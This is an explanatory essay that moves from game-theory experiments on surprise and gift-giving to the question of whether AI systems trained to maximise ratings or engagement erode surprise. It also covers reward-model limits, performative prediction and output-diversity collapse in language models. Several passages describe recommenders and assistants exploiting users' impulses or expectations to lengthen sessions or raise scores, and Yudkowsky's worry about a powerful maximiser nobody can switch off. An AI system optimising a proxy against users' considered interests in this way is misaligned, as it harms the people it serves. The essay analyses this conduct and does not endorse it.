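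Wrong guesses have consequences in ordinary life. A woman who expects a party every evening keeps turning down other invitations and coming home to an empty flat. After a week or two she will probably stop expecting one, and her friends can then surprise her.

### Gifts that come only sometimes

*Gift giving with emotions* (Ruffle, 1999) models gift giving as a game whose payoffs include surprise, disappointment, embarrassment and pride. These emotions arise when people compare a gift with what they expected to give or receive. Depending on their beliefs and the gift's cost, the equilibrium may be to give, not to give, or to give at random with some fixed probability, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

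A simpler model with invented figures can produce all three results. Suppose a giver gets 10 points of pleasure from bringing a gift to someone who expected nothing, and none if the recipient was sure of a gift. If he brings nothing, he loses 4 points to embarrassment when the recipient was sure of a gift, and none when they expected nothing. Between these extremes, both amounts vary linearly with how likely the recipient thought a gift was.

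| Cost of the gift | If the recipient expects nothing | If the recipient is sure of a gift | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | He gives | He gives | He always gives |
| 7 | He gives | He doesn't give | He gives half the time |
| 12 | He doesn't give | He doesn't give | He never gives |

The recipient is surprised only in the middle row. If he always gives, the recipient knows what is coming. If he gives half the time, each gift raises the recipient's belief from 50% to 100%. He doesn't have to commit to this plan, because giving and not giving leave him equally well off.

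The giver is equally badly off whether or not he gives. If he gives, he gains 5 points of pleasure but loses 7, for a net loss of 2. If he doesn't, he loses 2 points to embarrassment. Ruffle found that the giver was worse off in every equilibrium in his model, even when he counted emotions and fairness as part of the giver's welfare.

A husband's decision to buy flowers is more likely to depend on things his wife can't see, such as whether he passed the stall or had a bad meeting, than on a coin toss. He knows why he bought them today, but his choice looks random to her. If he bought flowers every Friday, she would soon expect them, and if an assistant arranged a gift every day, she would expect those even sooner.

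A person can want to defy expectations without caring about surprise. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) describes a game in which one player can leave another with $5 or offer them a choice. The second player can then keep $9 and give the first $1, or keep $1 and give the first $9. Suppose the second player wants to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. If the first player expected them to keep the $9, the offer was generous, and the second player would rather reward it by giving the $9 away. If the first player expected to receive the $9, the offer was selfish, and the second player would rather keep the money.

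Either way, the second player wants to do what the first doesn't expect, so no fixed plan is an equilibrium.

### Do givers try to exceed expectations?

Experiments have tested whether givers respond to expectations, mostly with the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has no say. Money alone doesn't explain how people play it. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews an experiment in which some people paid a dollar to avoid playing, even though they could have played and kept everything. They may not have wanted to disappoint someone who expected a share, although Capraro and colleagues attribute much of the behaviour in such games to people's views of what is right.

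Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015), in *Surprising Gifts*, proposed that givers dislike falling short of what recipients expect and also enjoy exceeding it. They did not assume that the recipient expects one particular sum. The recipient thinks various sums are possible, and the giver compares the gift with all of them. If the gift is t, the whole pot counts as 1, and h(x) is how likely the recipient thought the sum x was, the giver's feelings about surprise are

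S(t) = a × ∫₀ᵗ (t − x) h(x) dx − b × ∫ₜ¹ (x − t) h(x) dx

The first part adds up the amounts by which the gift beats the smaller sums, and the second adds up the amounts by which it falls short of the larger ones. The weight a is how much the giver enjoys exceeding expectations, and b is how much they mind disappointing them. For example, if a recipient thinks €2 and €6 are equally likely and gets €4, the gift is €2 better than one possibility and €2 worse than the other. Each difference counts at half weight because the two sums are equally likely, so the total is a − b, and the giver feels good about the gift only if a is larger than b. The giver then balances S(t) against the value of the money they keep.

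The model predicts that some people will give more to recipients who expect less. Take a giver with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 who is wondering whether to add another euro to a gift. If the recipient expects little, the gift may already be above 80% of what they thought possible, weighted by likelihood. The extra euro is then worth

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3

If the recipient expects a lot, and the gift is above only 20% of the amounts they thought possible, the extra euro is worth 0.7. So this giver is more generous to someone with low expectations. If the weights are reversed, the values swap and the giver is more generous to someone with high expectations. If the giver cares equally about both kinds of surprise, the extra euro is worth the same in both cases, so the giver would look like someone who ignores expectations.

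To test this, Khalmetski and colleagues ran a classroom experiment with 386 students in Frankfurt. Each of 191 givers had €14 to divide with an anonymous recipient. The recipients guessed the average gift, and the closest guess won €8. They did not know that the givers could respond to their guesses. Before learning the recipient's guess, each giver said how much they would give for every possible guess up to €9, in steps of 50 cents, and for any higher guess. Each giver made 19 decisions, and the researchers carried out the one that matched the recipient's guess.

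The actual gifts showed no relationship to the actual guesses. But 53.9% of givers responded systematically to expectations across their own 19 decisions. In 10,000 simulations with random gifts, the share was never above 9.4%. Most of these givers gave more when the recipient expected more, by an average of 58 cents for each extra euro expected. The rest, 16.2% of all givers, gave more when the recipient expected less. These opposite responses largely cancelled out in the overall figures.

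One objection is that the researchers had passed on the recipients' guesses without their knowledge. In a later experiment, they asked recipients for permission first, and 88 out of 90 agreed in exchange for an extra €2.50. The results were similar.

| Share of givers who | First experiment | With recipients' permission |
|---|---|---|
| Responded systematically to expectations | 53.9% | 58.0% |
| Gave more when the recipient expected more | 37.7% | 43.2% |
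| Gave more when the recipient expected less | 16.2% | 14.8% |

The recipients still made their guesses before they knew about this option. If they had known, they could have overstated their guesses to make givers feel guilty, or understated them to attract givers who like surprising people.

It is less certain that the smaller group wanted to surprise anyone. A giver who sends €5 to someone expecting €2 but only €2 to someone expecting €8 may think the second person is greedy. The method may also exaggerate how much givers care about the recipient's guess, because answering the same question for 19 different guesses may make them feel that the guess should matter. Khalmetski and colleagues doubt that this affects their main conclusions, because experiments that asked for only one decision gave results consistent with theirs.

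The wish to exceed expectations also seems to depend on the setting. In *Public goods games and psychological utility*, Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016) applied the model to a game in which two people each decide how much to pay into a shared fund. Among people who responded clearly to the other player's expectations, 95% were mainly avoiding guilt and 5% were mainly seeking to surprise. People may feel they owe a contribution to a shared fund, and paying more than they owe is a less obvious way to delight someone.

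### Wanting credit for the surprise

Givers may also want the recipient to know that a surprise was deliberate. A recipient who hoped for €2 and got €5 might think the giver had misjudged what people expect. In Khalmetski and colleagues' second experiment, every giver saw the recipient's guess before dividing €10, but only some of the recipients knew this. Givers gave an average of €1.68 when the recipient knew and €1.01 when the recipient didn't. The share who gave more than the recipient guessed also fell, from 28.4% to 11.7%.

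A follow-up found a smaller difference, €3.05 against €2.63 out of €14, and just over half the givers didn't change their gift. Dhami and colleagues found no such overall difference in their game. So the effect may be real for some people, but it doesn't appear reliably when people give.

These experiments measure what givers want. The researchers did not ask recipients whether they enjoyed the surprise, and many probably had little to enjoy. In the first experiment, recipients guessed €4.70 on average, but the average gift was €3.25.

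Givers' wishes are a poor guide to what recipients will enjoy. *The Smile-Seeking Hypothesis* found that givers often chose the gift they thought would get the best reaction over the one they thought would satisfy the recipient most. A woman whose friends love to see her astonished may get a surprise party every year when she would prefer a quiet dinner.

### What people don't foresee

The result that an uncommitted executioner can never surprise his prisoner holds only if the prisoner knows exactly what the executioner wants, knows that nothing binds the executioner, and follows the argument to its end. If the executioner can choose from 365 days, the argument takes hundreds of steps to conclude that the prisoner should confidently expect to die on the first of January. Few people would reason like this, and the woman in the flat has less reason to try, since she doesn't know how badly her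 friends want to surprise her or when they are free.

Friends also commit to a date without thinking of it as a commitment. Once they have paid a deposit on a room for the 14th, they won't move the party to the 9th just because the guest of honor seems less suspicious. They didn't choose the date at random, but if she doesn't know which nights the room was free, she can't predict it any better than a random one.

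A person can be surprised by a party even when she expects one. Suppose she is 95% sure that her friends will hold one in the next 30 days, and thinks every day is equally likely. On the first morning, she gives a party that evening a chance of about 3%. If she opens the door that night to a crowd, her confidence that there would be a party this month rises only from 95% to 100%, but her confidence that it would be that night rises from about 3% to 100%.

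The 5% chance of no party matters more as the month goes on. If there has been no party by the last day, she thinks there is about a 39% chance of one that evening, so it could still surprise her. The prisoner's argument starts from certainty about the last day, which she never has. Her friends can't create this doubt just by telling her the party might not happen, because she has to believe they might really call it off.

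How much suspicion spoils a surprise also depends on the person. Bjorndahl and colleagues describe a version of the proposal in which Alice would be upset if she suspected it at all, or suspected that Bob thought she suspected it, and so on without end. They show that Bob then has no plan he could reasonably defend. Most people tolerate more suspicion than that. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance of a party will usually go about her day as if there won't be one, and can still be delighted when there is.

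## Does maximising predicted satisfaction destroy these goods?

Friends who plan a surprise party can imagine how the woman will feel when she opens the door. A system trained on ratings works from a score. The worry that it can raise the score while removing what made an outcome satisfying rests on four premises:

1. Some outcomes are worth more because of what the person expected, why someone acted, or whether anyone had forecast the person.
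2. The score leaves these things out.
3. A system that maximises the score changes them for the worse.
4. The person loses more from the change than they gain from getting more of what they rated highly.

The experiments on spoilers, presents and prediction give the opening premise some support, though the effects are often small and differ between people. The rest of the argument depends on how the system works.

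### What the score leaves out

A typical reward model gives a response a numerical score based only on the prompt and the response itself. If a man asks a chatbot for a short mystery story, the story's score doesn't depend on whether he has already read six of the chatbot's mysteries this week and noticed that the gardener was the culprit in all of them.

The prompt and response leave out the reason for an act too. "Good luck with the interview today" might come from a friend who remembered the date, or from a program that messages everyone with an interview in their calendar. A reward model that has only the words gives both messages the same score. The prompt and response also don't show whether the system had forecast the person's reaction, or how confidently.

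Some of this information can still reach the reward model, because a prompt may include earlier conversation or a request such as "don't tell me how it ends". Surprise also affects ratings, so a story whose twist surprised most raters will score well. But the reward model then treats the surprise as a feature of the story, even though it also depended on what those raters had read before. Comparing answers in pairs adds another error, because a rater who reads two versions of a mystery with the same murderer already knows who did it when they start the second.

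Developers could give a reward model more inputs, such as an estimate of what the reader expects, so the premise about missing information is true of the usual design but not of every possible system.

### A gift every day

Suppose an assistant can have a pastry delivered to a woman's desk. The pastry gives her v points of pleasure even when she was sure it would come. Her enjoyment of the surprise adds 1 − p points, where p is the probability she had given to getting a pastry that day. If the assistant picks days at random and she has learned the fraction of days, f, on which it sends one, then p equals f and each pastry is worth v + 1 − f points.

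At first the assistant sends a pastry one day in ten, and she rates each one at v + 0.9. From these ratings, the assistant predicts v + 0.9 for a day with a pastry and 0 for a day without, so it starts sending one every day. She soon expects a pastry every morning, and each is worth only v.

To find the best steady frequency, we multiply the worth of a pastry by how often one comes:

Average worth per day = f × (v + 1 − f)

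This is highest when f = (v + 1)/2, and the average is then ((v + 1)/2)². The table gives the results for two values of v.

| How often a pastry comes | Worth per day if v = 0.2 | Worth per day if v = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| One day in ten | 0.11 | 0.094 |
| Best steady frequency (60% or 52% of days) | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Every day | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Daily delivery removes the surprise in both cases. If v is 0.2, the woman is still better off than she was with one pastry every ten days. But if v is 0.04, she gets less than half the value she had before.

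The difference between daily delivery and the original practice is (1 − f) × (v − f), where f is the original frequency, so daily delivery is an improvement whenever v is greater than f. Slightly unexpectedly, this means optimisation does less harm to gifts that used to be very rare. A woman who got a pastry once a year lost almost nothing when the pastries stopped being a surprise, because she had been surprised only once a year.

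Daily delivery compares less favourably with the best plan, giving her 44% less when v is 0.2 and 85% less when v is 0.04.

The example leaves out disappointment. On a day without a pastry, her belief falls from f to 0, and she may mind. If a fall hurts c times as much as an equal rise pleases, the average worth per day becomes

f × v + (1 − c) × f × (1 − f)

When c is 1, the good and bad surprises cancel out, so daily delivery is best. With v at 0.2, daily delivery is already best once c reaches 0.8. Loss aversion like that of the League of Legends players would make c greater than 1, and removing the surprise would then make her better off. So the example counts against the assistant only if an ordinary day without a pastry doesn't bother her much.

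### Why more ratings don't fix it

Falling ratings do not lead the system to correct its mistake. After a few weeks of daily pastries, she rates each one at 0.2 instead of 1.1. Retrained on the new ratings, the system predicts 0.2 for a pastry and still predicts 0 for a day without one, so it continues the daily pastries.

If pastries cost something, a fall in ratings can change the system's behaviour, but the result may be no better. Suppose each pastry costs the equivalent of 0.4 points. Daily pastries then score −0.2 each, and the retrained system stops sending them. It may never start again, because it has no new ratings to learn from. If it does try one after a long gap, the woman is astonished, the pastry scores about 0.8 after costs, and the system goes back to sending one every day. It could instead settle at sending pastries on 80% of days, where each one scores zero and the system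 has no reason to send more or fewer. But the woman's benefit then only covers the cost, whereas pastries on 40% of days would leave a net gain of 0.16 points a day.

The system goes wrong because it scores each pastry separately, even though each one makes all the others less surprising. Suppose v is 0.2 and she gets 60 pastries in 100 days. A 61st is worth about 0.6 points by itself, but it also raises her expectation by one percentage point, which lowers the value of each of the other 60 by 0.01, or 0.6 in total. The gain and loss cancel, which is why 60% is the best frequency, but the system's score for the 61st pastry includes only the gain.

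A careful experiment can lead to the same mistake. If the company sends pastries on randomly chosen days and compares her mood on those days with her mood on others, it will correctly find that a pastry helps, but it won't learn what happens when pastries are common, because it hasn't made them common. To learn that, it would have to send pastries to different people at different frequencies for long enough that their expectations adjusted, and compare their satisfaction over the whole period.

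Researchers call a prediction performative when making it changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes performatively stable models from performatively optimal ones. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. An optimal model is the best one when its effect on the data is also taken into account. A model can be one without being the other. The paper is about a model's errors, but the distinction also applies to the woman's satisfaction. When pastries are free, daily delivery is stable because the ratings it produces always favour another pastry, but delivery on 60% of days is optimal.

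The stable model is hard to correct using only the data it helps produce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that a predictor is stable when the data it brings about can't refute the claim that it is the best. Similarly, the woman's ratings of daily pastries contain no sign that she would have liked them more if they had come less often.

The stable model can also be far from the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable model stays the same however strongly predictions affect the world, and it can be arbitrarily worse than the best model. In another of its examples, methods that search for a stable model end up at the worst model available.

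This resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects the idea that performative prediction is just another name for Goodhart's law. In the pastry example, at least, the ratings stay reliable, since each one accurately reflects how much she enjoyed that day's pastry.

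Her preferences don't change either. She wants a pastry and a surprise throughout, and a system that guarded perfectly against altering her tastes could still send her a pastry every day. Her case therefore differs from the ones that critics of preference learning often concentrate on, in which preferences change. Their concerns are reasonable. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, object that alignment research has usually treated what people want as stable, settled in advance and independent of their dealings with the AI. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, similarly argue that people form their preferences partly through using such systems, and that developers should attend to how those preferences develop.

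Kanwal and Tran also point out that measuring a preference can change it. Surprises pose a more basic problem. If friends ask a woman in May whether she would like a surprise party in June, she may answer honestly, but the question makes it harder to surprise her.

### What a reward can express

A cleverer score may not make the system send pastries on the right number of days. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied a general version of this problem in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current situation and what the system does in it, and not on how the situation came about.

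One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward that makes "always left" and "always up" equally good also makes it equally good to go left from some squares and up from others, which the designer wanted to rule out.

Another of their examples can be restated with pastries. Suppose the assistant should send a pastry on either Monday or Tuesday, but not both. Let a be the score for sending one on Monday and b the score for sending one on Tuesday, with 0 for sending nothing. Sending one only on Monday must beat sending one on both days, so a must be greater than a + b, which makes b negative. But sending one only on Tuesday must beat sending none, which requires b to be positive, so no pair of scores meets both conditions.

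Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small artificial environments, most with four situations and three possible actions. In nearly every setting they tried, a reward could express some but not all of the tasks, and fewer when the acceptable plans differed more from one another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a reward can reproduce a ranking of plans.

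The proofs by Abel and colleagues cover only plans without randomness, and surprise often needs a random plan. If every pastry has the same score s, sending one on a fraction f of days gives an average daily score of f × s. Sending one every day is then best if s is positive, and never sending one is best if s is negative. If s is zero, all frequencies tie. So no fixed score per pastry can make sending one on 60% of days the single best choice.

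These results are less damaging than they sound, because a designer can describe the situation in more detail. If the description includes whether a pastry has already come this week, a Markov reward can easily express "exactly one". Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on the whole history partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning becomes very hard. The assistant also needs more than a history of deliveries, because people can expect things without evidence, like the woman who talked herself into expecting a party.

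If the description included what she expects, the right score for each pastry would be v + 1 minus that expectation. The system would still have to look ahead, because a pastry today makes tomorrow's less surprising. Even if it did, once she expected a pastry on 60% of days, sending one this morning might always be worth slightly more than holding back. The system would then need a way to commit to its plan, as the executioner does in the hangman puzzle.

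A reward model for a chatbot usually scores a whole answer, so it can give a high score to a story whose last page overturns the first. But because it scores each story separately, it can't detect when a hundred of them use the same twist.

### Surprises, gestures and forecasts

Maximising predicted satisfaction doesn't have to destroy surprise, because the system's forecast and the person's forecast are separate. A music service might predict with 95% confidence that a man will love a guitarist from Mali he has never heard of, while he has almost no expectation of hearing her tonight. The better the service's forecast, the more likely the surprise is to be pleasant. But the service can destroy the surprise if it repeats what worked until he can forecast its choices too.

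Maximising predicted satisfaction is a greater threat to unprompted gestures. Suppose an assistant messages a woman on the evening after a funeral to ask how she is. The message is unprompted in the sense that she didn't ask for it. But if developers trained the assistant by rewarding messages that people liked, the prospect of her liking this one is a large part of why the assistant sends it.

Training alone can't settle the matter, since parents also praise children for being kind, and nobody concludes that a kind adult is still working for the praise. A better test is whether the act shows anything about the giver. In the earlier example, an unprompted call raised a man's belief that his friend cared from 50% to 91%, because an indifferent friend was so unlikely to call. A system trained to please will send the message whether or not anything in it corresponds to caring. The message is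 equally likely either way, so a belief that starts at 50% stays there. The woman may still find the message comforting and well timed.

An assistant that prompts other people to act can also weaken their gestures. Suppose the man learns that assistants now remind everybody to ring their friends, and that a reminded friend behaves like one who has been asked. A call then raises his belief only to 60%. This affects even friends who would have rung anyway, since he can't tell them apart from the rest. If he never learns about the reminders, he rates the call as highly as before, so nothing in his ratings would lead the system to stop sending them.

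How bad this is depends on whether the good lies in his experience or in how the call came about. Kirk and colleagues argue that a relationship between a person and an AI gets its significance mainly from how the person perceives it, and that it matters little whether the AI feels anything. On that view, a convincing message from an assistant may lack nothing important. But the man's belief that his friend thought of him is about the friend, and it can be false however much he enjoys it.

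The argument about the shopper who doesn't want the shop to forecast their choices depends on what they mind. If they dislike a message saying "we knew you'd pick that", they will probably rate the app lower when it appears, and the system can learn to stop showing it. The ordinary score handles this complaint quite well, although the system still forecasts their choices.

If shoppers mind the shop filling the first page with products it predicts they will choose, the ratings are less useful. Shoppers may click on the predicted biscuits because they are there, and the shop counts the click as a success. A shopper who gives in to the prediction also makes it look more accurate, as in Naito and Shirado's box game.

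The argument is strongest if the shopper minds that the forecast exists at all. A system that maximises their predicted satisfaction has to predict them, and a more accurate prediction is a bigger intrusion. Choosing a better biscuit can't make up for that. At most, the system could predict less about this particular shopper and rely on what people in general like. But few people seem to hold this view firmly enough to accept a noticeably worse service, and researchers haven't yet run experiments that ask them to accept one.

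Some shoppers will try to prove the forecast wrong. If the shop tells them they will choose oat biscuits, they choose ginger, and vice versa, so no definite forecast can come true once they hear it. Suppose the shop instead announces the probability that they will choose oat, and they choose it less often when that probability is higher. If they react to forecasts of ginger in the same way, a forecast of 50% will be exactly right. But that forecast won't help the shop guess which biscuits they will choose, so these shoppers presumably still get the unpredictability they wanted.

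### Clicks and second thoughts

So far the ratings have been honest reports of what people liked, but many online platforms rely instead on what people do, such as what they click and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this can go wrong even when a platform's only aim is its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has finished it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away, though they would probably have welcomed a refill of salad.

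Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having two parts. The impulsive part reacts to each item and sometimes moves straight on to the next. When it doesn't, the reflective part decides whether to stay. The researchers treat the reflective part's preferences as what the person really wants.

Suppose a user's reflective part wants five items per visit on average, each worth 1.5 points, and every item takes time worth 1 point. Once the user has had enough, they may still continue on impulse. These invented figures show what happens as the platform finds more tempting material.

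| Chance that impulse carries the user on | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 9 | −1.5 |

Visits get longer as the benefit shrinks. A user who foresees the outcome in the last row won't open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit. But longer visits aren't always a bad sign. If the platform had found material that the reflective part wanted more of, both columns would have risen.

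This is a different fault from the one in the pastry example. The woman enjoys each pastry and doesn't regret it, so a system that corrected for impulsiveness would still send too many. The two faults can have opposite effects. A platform that maximises viewing time may end every episode on a cliffhanger and supply more suspense than viewers want.

Behavioural data is particularly poor at recording a wish not to be predicted. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly reflect quick, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn those patterns instead of people's considered choices. *Recommended Selves* (2026) adds that behaviour doesn't reveal second-order preferences, or preferences about which of one's desires to act on. Someone may click on gossip about a faded film star every time and still wish they were less inclined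 to. Similarly, a shopper may accept every suggestion and still wish they were choosing for themselves.

Users can try to correct the system by behaving differently, but this takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models someone who opens a music service at work wanting calm music, but who listens for longer when it plays something else. The service benefits from longer sessions, so it has an incentive to offer the other music. If she would listen to 10 tracks of calm music or 20 of the other kind, she has to reject the other kind more than half the time before offering calm music produces longer sessions on average. Someone who wanted to be surprised would similarly have to reject things they liked, and the system might infer only that they no longer liked them.

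### Pleasant surprises and fragile value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a more ambitious version of the argument in a series of essays about what would make a future worth living in. His summary, *31 Laws of Fun*, includes the rule that people should look forward to improvements in their lives without knowing exactly what they will be, so that each comes as a pleasant surprise. The woman who is fairly sure of a party this month but doesn't know which night has this mix of general expectation and hidden details.

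The essay behind this rule appeared in January 2009. A reader commenting on a later discussion of it, *[SEQ RERUN] Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises*, objected that people get more enjoyment from holidays they plan in advance and like to feel in control. This is a fair objection to hiding everything. Someone who has booked a week in Lisbon can enjoy reading about the city beforehand and still be surprised by a street they turn into. Advance knowledge also matters more when people have choices to make. A student choosing a degree wants to know where it leads, not to be surprised later.

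Another of the rules is that nobody should arrange people's lives so thoroughly that they no longer need to plan their own futures. Yudkowsky suggests that a good world might run on stable rules that are the same for everyone, rather than on something optimising each person's life individually. An example is a library that shelves its books in the same order for every visitor. Visitors may find a novel less efficiently than they would with a page of personal recommendations, but they find it themselves.

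In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that leaving out one part of what people value could make the future almost worthless. One of his examples is a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which finds one excellent experience and replays it for ever. He expects most maximising systems to explore only as much as is useful, then stick with the best thing they find. In another example, a mind feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped no one. This resembles the case of the hidden reminder behind the friend's call.

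The pastry example supports a weaker claim. With surprise left out of the score, the woman lost between 44% and 85% of what she could have had, and in one case she still ended up better off than when she started. The pastry was worth something without the surprise, she had the rest of her life to enjoy, and she could cancel the deliveries. Yudkowsky is thinking of a system powerful enough to shape everything, with nobody left who could turn it off. The same omission would do far more damage there, but partly because the system is so powerful.

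*Varieties of Doom*, a November 2025 essay, replies that Yudkowsky's way of thinking about values makes boredom look more arbitrary than it is. Yudkowsky relies on the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent assigns every outcome a number and pursues the highest average. The essay argues that the classic version of this theory can't represent boredom, or a preference such as "I miss Summer in Winter and Winter in Summer".

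This is true if an outcome is a single moment, because summer then has the same number whatever came before it. But the theory also allows an outcome to be a whole year, and a year with both seasons can have a higher number than one with twelve months of summer. The pastry assistant had the same problem because it scored each delivery separately, even though how often they came was what mattered.

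*Varieties of Doom* also predicts that capable AI agents will have something like boredom. Systems that generate text one piece at a time can get stuck repeating themselves, because each repetition makes another more likely, so their designers need a way to break the loop. The essay suggests that human boredom may be a similar mechanism working over longer periods. It estimates about a 90% chance that AI successors would get bored in a way we would value.

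That prediction is about what AI systems would want for themselves. An assistant could avoid repetition in its own work and still send the woman the same gift every morning. Even if it learned that people get bored, it might just vary the pastries, sending an almond croissant on Monday and a cinnamon bun on Tuesday, and she would still expect the delivery at ten o'clock.

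## What have trained models and recommenders done to surprise?

Variety across a system's outputs is different from the surprise that one person feels. If three couples ask a chatbot for a wedding toast idea and it gives them all the same story about a ship leaving harbour, the guests at each wedding may still be surprised. Only someone who attends all three will notice the repetition. Researchers who study language models mostly measure variety, because a computer can do it without any readers.

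The two are connected when the same person keeps coming back, like the woman with the daily pastry. Someone who asks for a bedtime story every night will soon notice if the chatbot has only a few to tell.

### How alike are the answers?

Researchers usually compare answers by turning each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity score for two answers is close to 1 if they mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

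In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests, based on ones people had sent to a chatbot, and collected 50 answers to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

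*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the sameness. If one metaphor compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief, the ideas differ, but both answers are about time and written in a similar style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score about 0.7, and 20% to 32% score above 0.8. When Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8. So some of the sameness is real, but much of the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 comes from answering the same question.

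The time metaphors were the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, which described them as forming two visible groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label 2,150 of the original answers and found that 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving, which makes the models look even more alike. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models, so it is a poor guide to the others.

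Neither group compared the models with people. A classroom of students might also compare time to a river, as writers have since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing site, but suspected that most came from chatbots.

### How a slight preference for the familiar grows

One explanation for the sameness is that the people who compare answers slightly prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they found that raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful. They measured typicality by how probable each answer was under a model not yet trained as an assistant.

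To see how this could affect a trained model, suppose the score that a reward model learns for an answer y is

r(y) = u(y) + α × log p(y)

Here u(y) is how good the answer really is, p(y) is how likely the original model was to produce it, and α is the strength of the bias. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the best result for the trained model is to produce each answer with a probability proportional to

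p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

When several answers are equally good, the last part is the same for all of them, so it makes no difference. That leaves the original probabilities raised to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

For example, suppose a model has four equally good jokes about coffee and tells the most common one four times as often as the rarest. If α is 0.1, the most common joke scores 0.14 more than the rarest, so raters choose it about 53% of the time when they compare the two. Few people would notice such a small bias. But if β is 0.05, training multiplies the ratio of the two jokes' frequencies by exp(0.14/0.05), or about 16. The model then tells the most common joke 64 times as often as the rarest.

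| | Before training | After training, β = 0.05 | After training, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 40% | 64% | 96% |
| Joke B | 30% | 27% | 4% |
| Joke C | 20% | 8% | 0.05% |
| Joke D | 10% | 1% | almost never |
| Chance that two users hear the same joke | 30% | 49% | 92% |

The raters' bias is the same in both of the last two columns. Only the penalty differs.

This arithmetic applies to any small preference. If 53% of raters preferred joke A because it mentioned a cat, training would favour it just as strongly. Training would also magnify the reward model's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each answer and found that reward models matched the average human rating less well when answers were similar in quality or people disagreed about them. So a reward model may score one of two equally popular stories higher, and training then makes the other rare.

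Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model they used to measure typicality. Those figures can't go directly into the formula, because they come from the average probability of each word or part of a word, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The raters were also judging helpfulness, and typical wording is often clearer. Preferring it may be reasonable when someone wants to know how to descale a kettle, but it is less certain that the same raters would prefer a typical ghost story.

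### Variety lost before any comparisons

Before preference training, developers normally use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Much of the variety in the model's answers disappears at this stage, before people's preference comparisons have any effect.

Zhang and colleagues measured how varied one large model's poems were at different stages of its training. On their scale, where 100% is the most varied, the original model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after preference training. Typicality bias in comparisons can explain only the second drop, which was smaller but still cut the remaining variety by about half.

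The example answers used in training seem to matter a great deal. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same kinds of training with different data. The first version learned from examples written by two other models and lost 62% of its original variety during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then removed another 4 percentage points. The second version started from the first one's fine-tuned model and learned from examples from a wider mix of sources. It regained some of the lost variety, then lost 23 points in preference training. Both ended with a little over a third of the variety they started with.

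Even the layout of a conversation may reduce variety. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that the markers showing whose turn it is to speak made a model's answers more alike, even when they set the model to choose its words more randomly. Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they are supposed to match, and that fine-tuning can correct too little variety as well as too much.

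Losing variety may also be worthwhile if the stories are better. When Karouzos and colleagues asked for 16 stories from the same prompt, the original model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, and the fully trained versions produced about 2.6. But an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Versions that skipped both fine-tuning and preference training kept nearly all their variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. Someone who wants only one story may be better off with the less varied model.

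That judge was another language model, so its verdict may not match people's. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that reward models were poor at capturing which stories people prefer, and often favoured AI-written stories over human-written ones.

### Is a single story less surprising?

A model could give everyone the same story and still surprise each of them, if the story was good enough. To find out whether trained models write less surprising stories, researchers have to look for surprise within each story.

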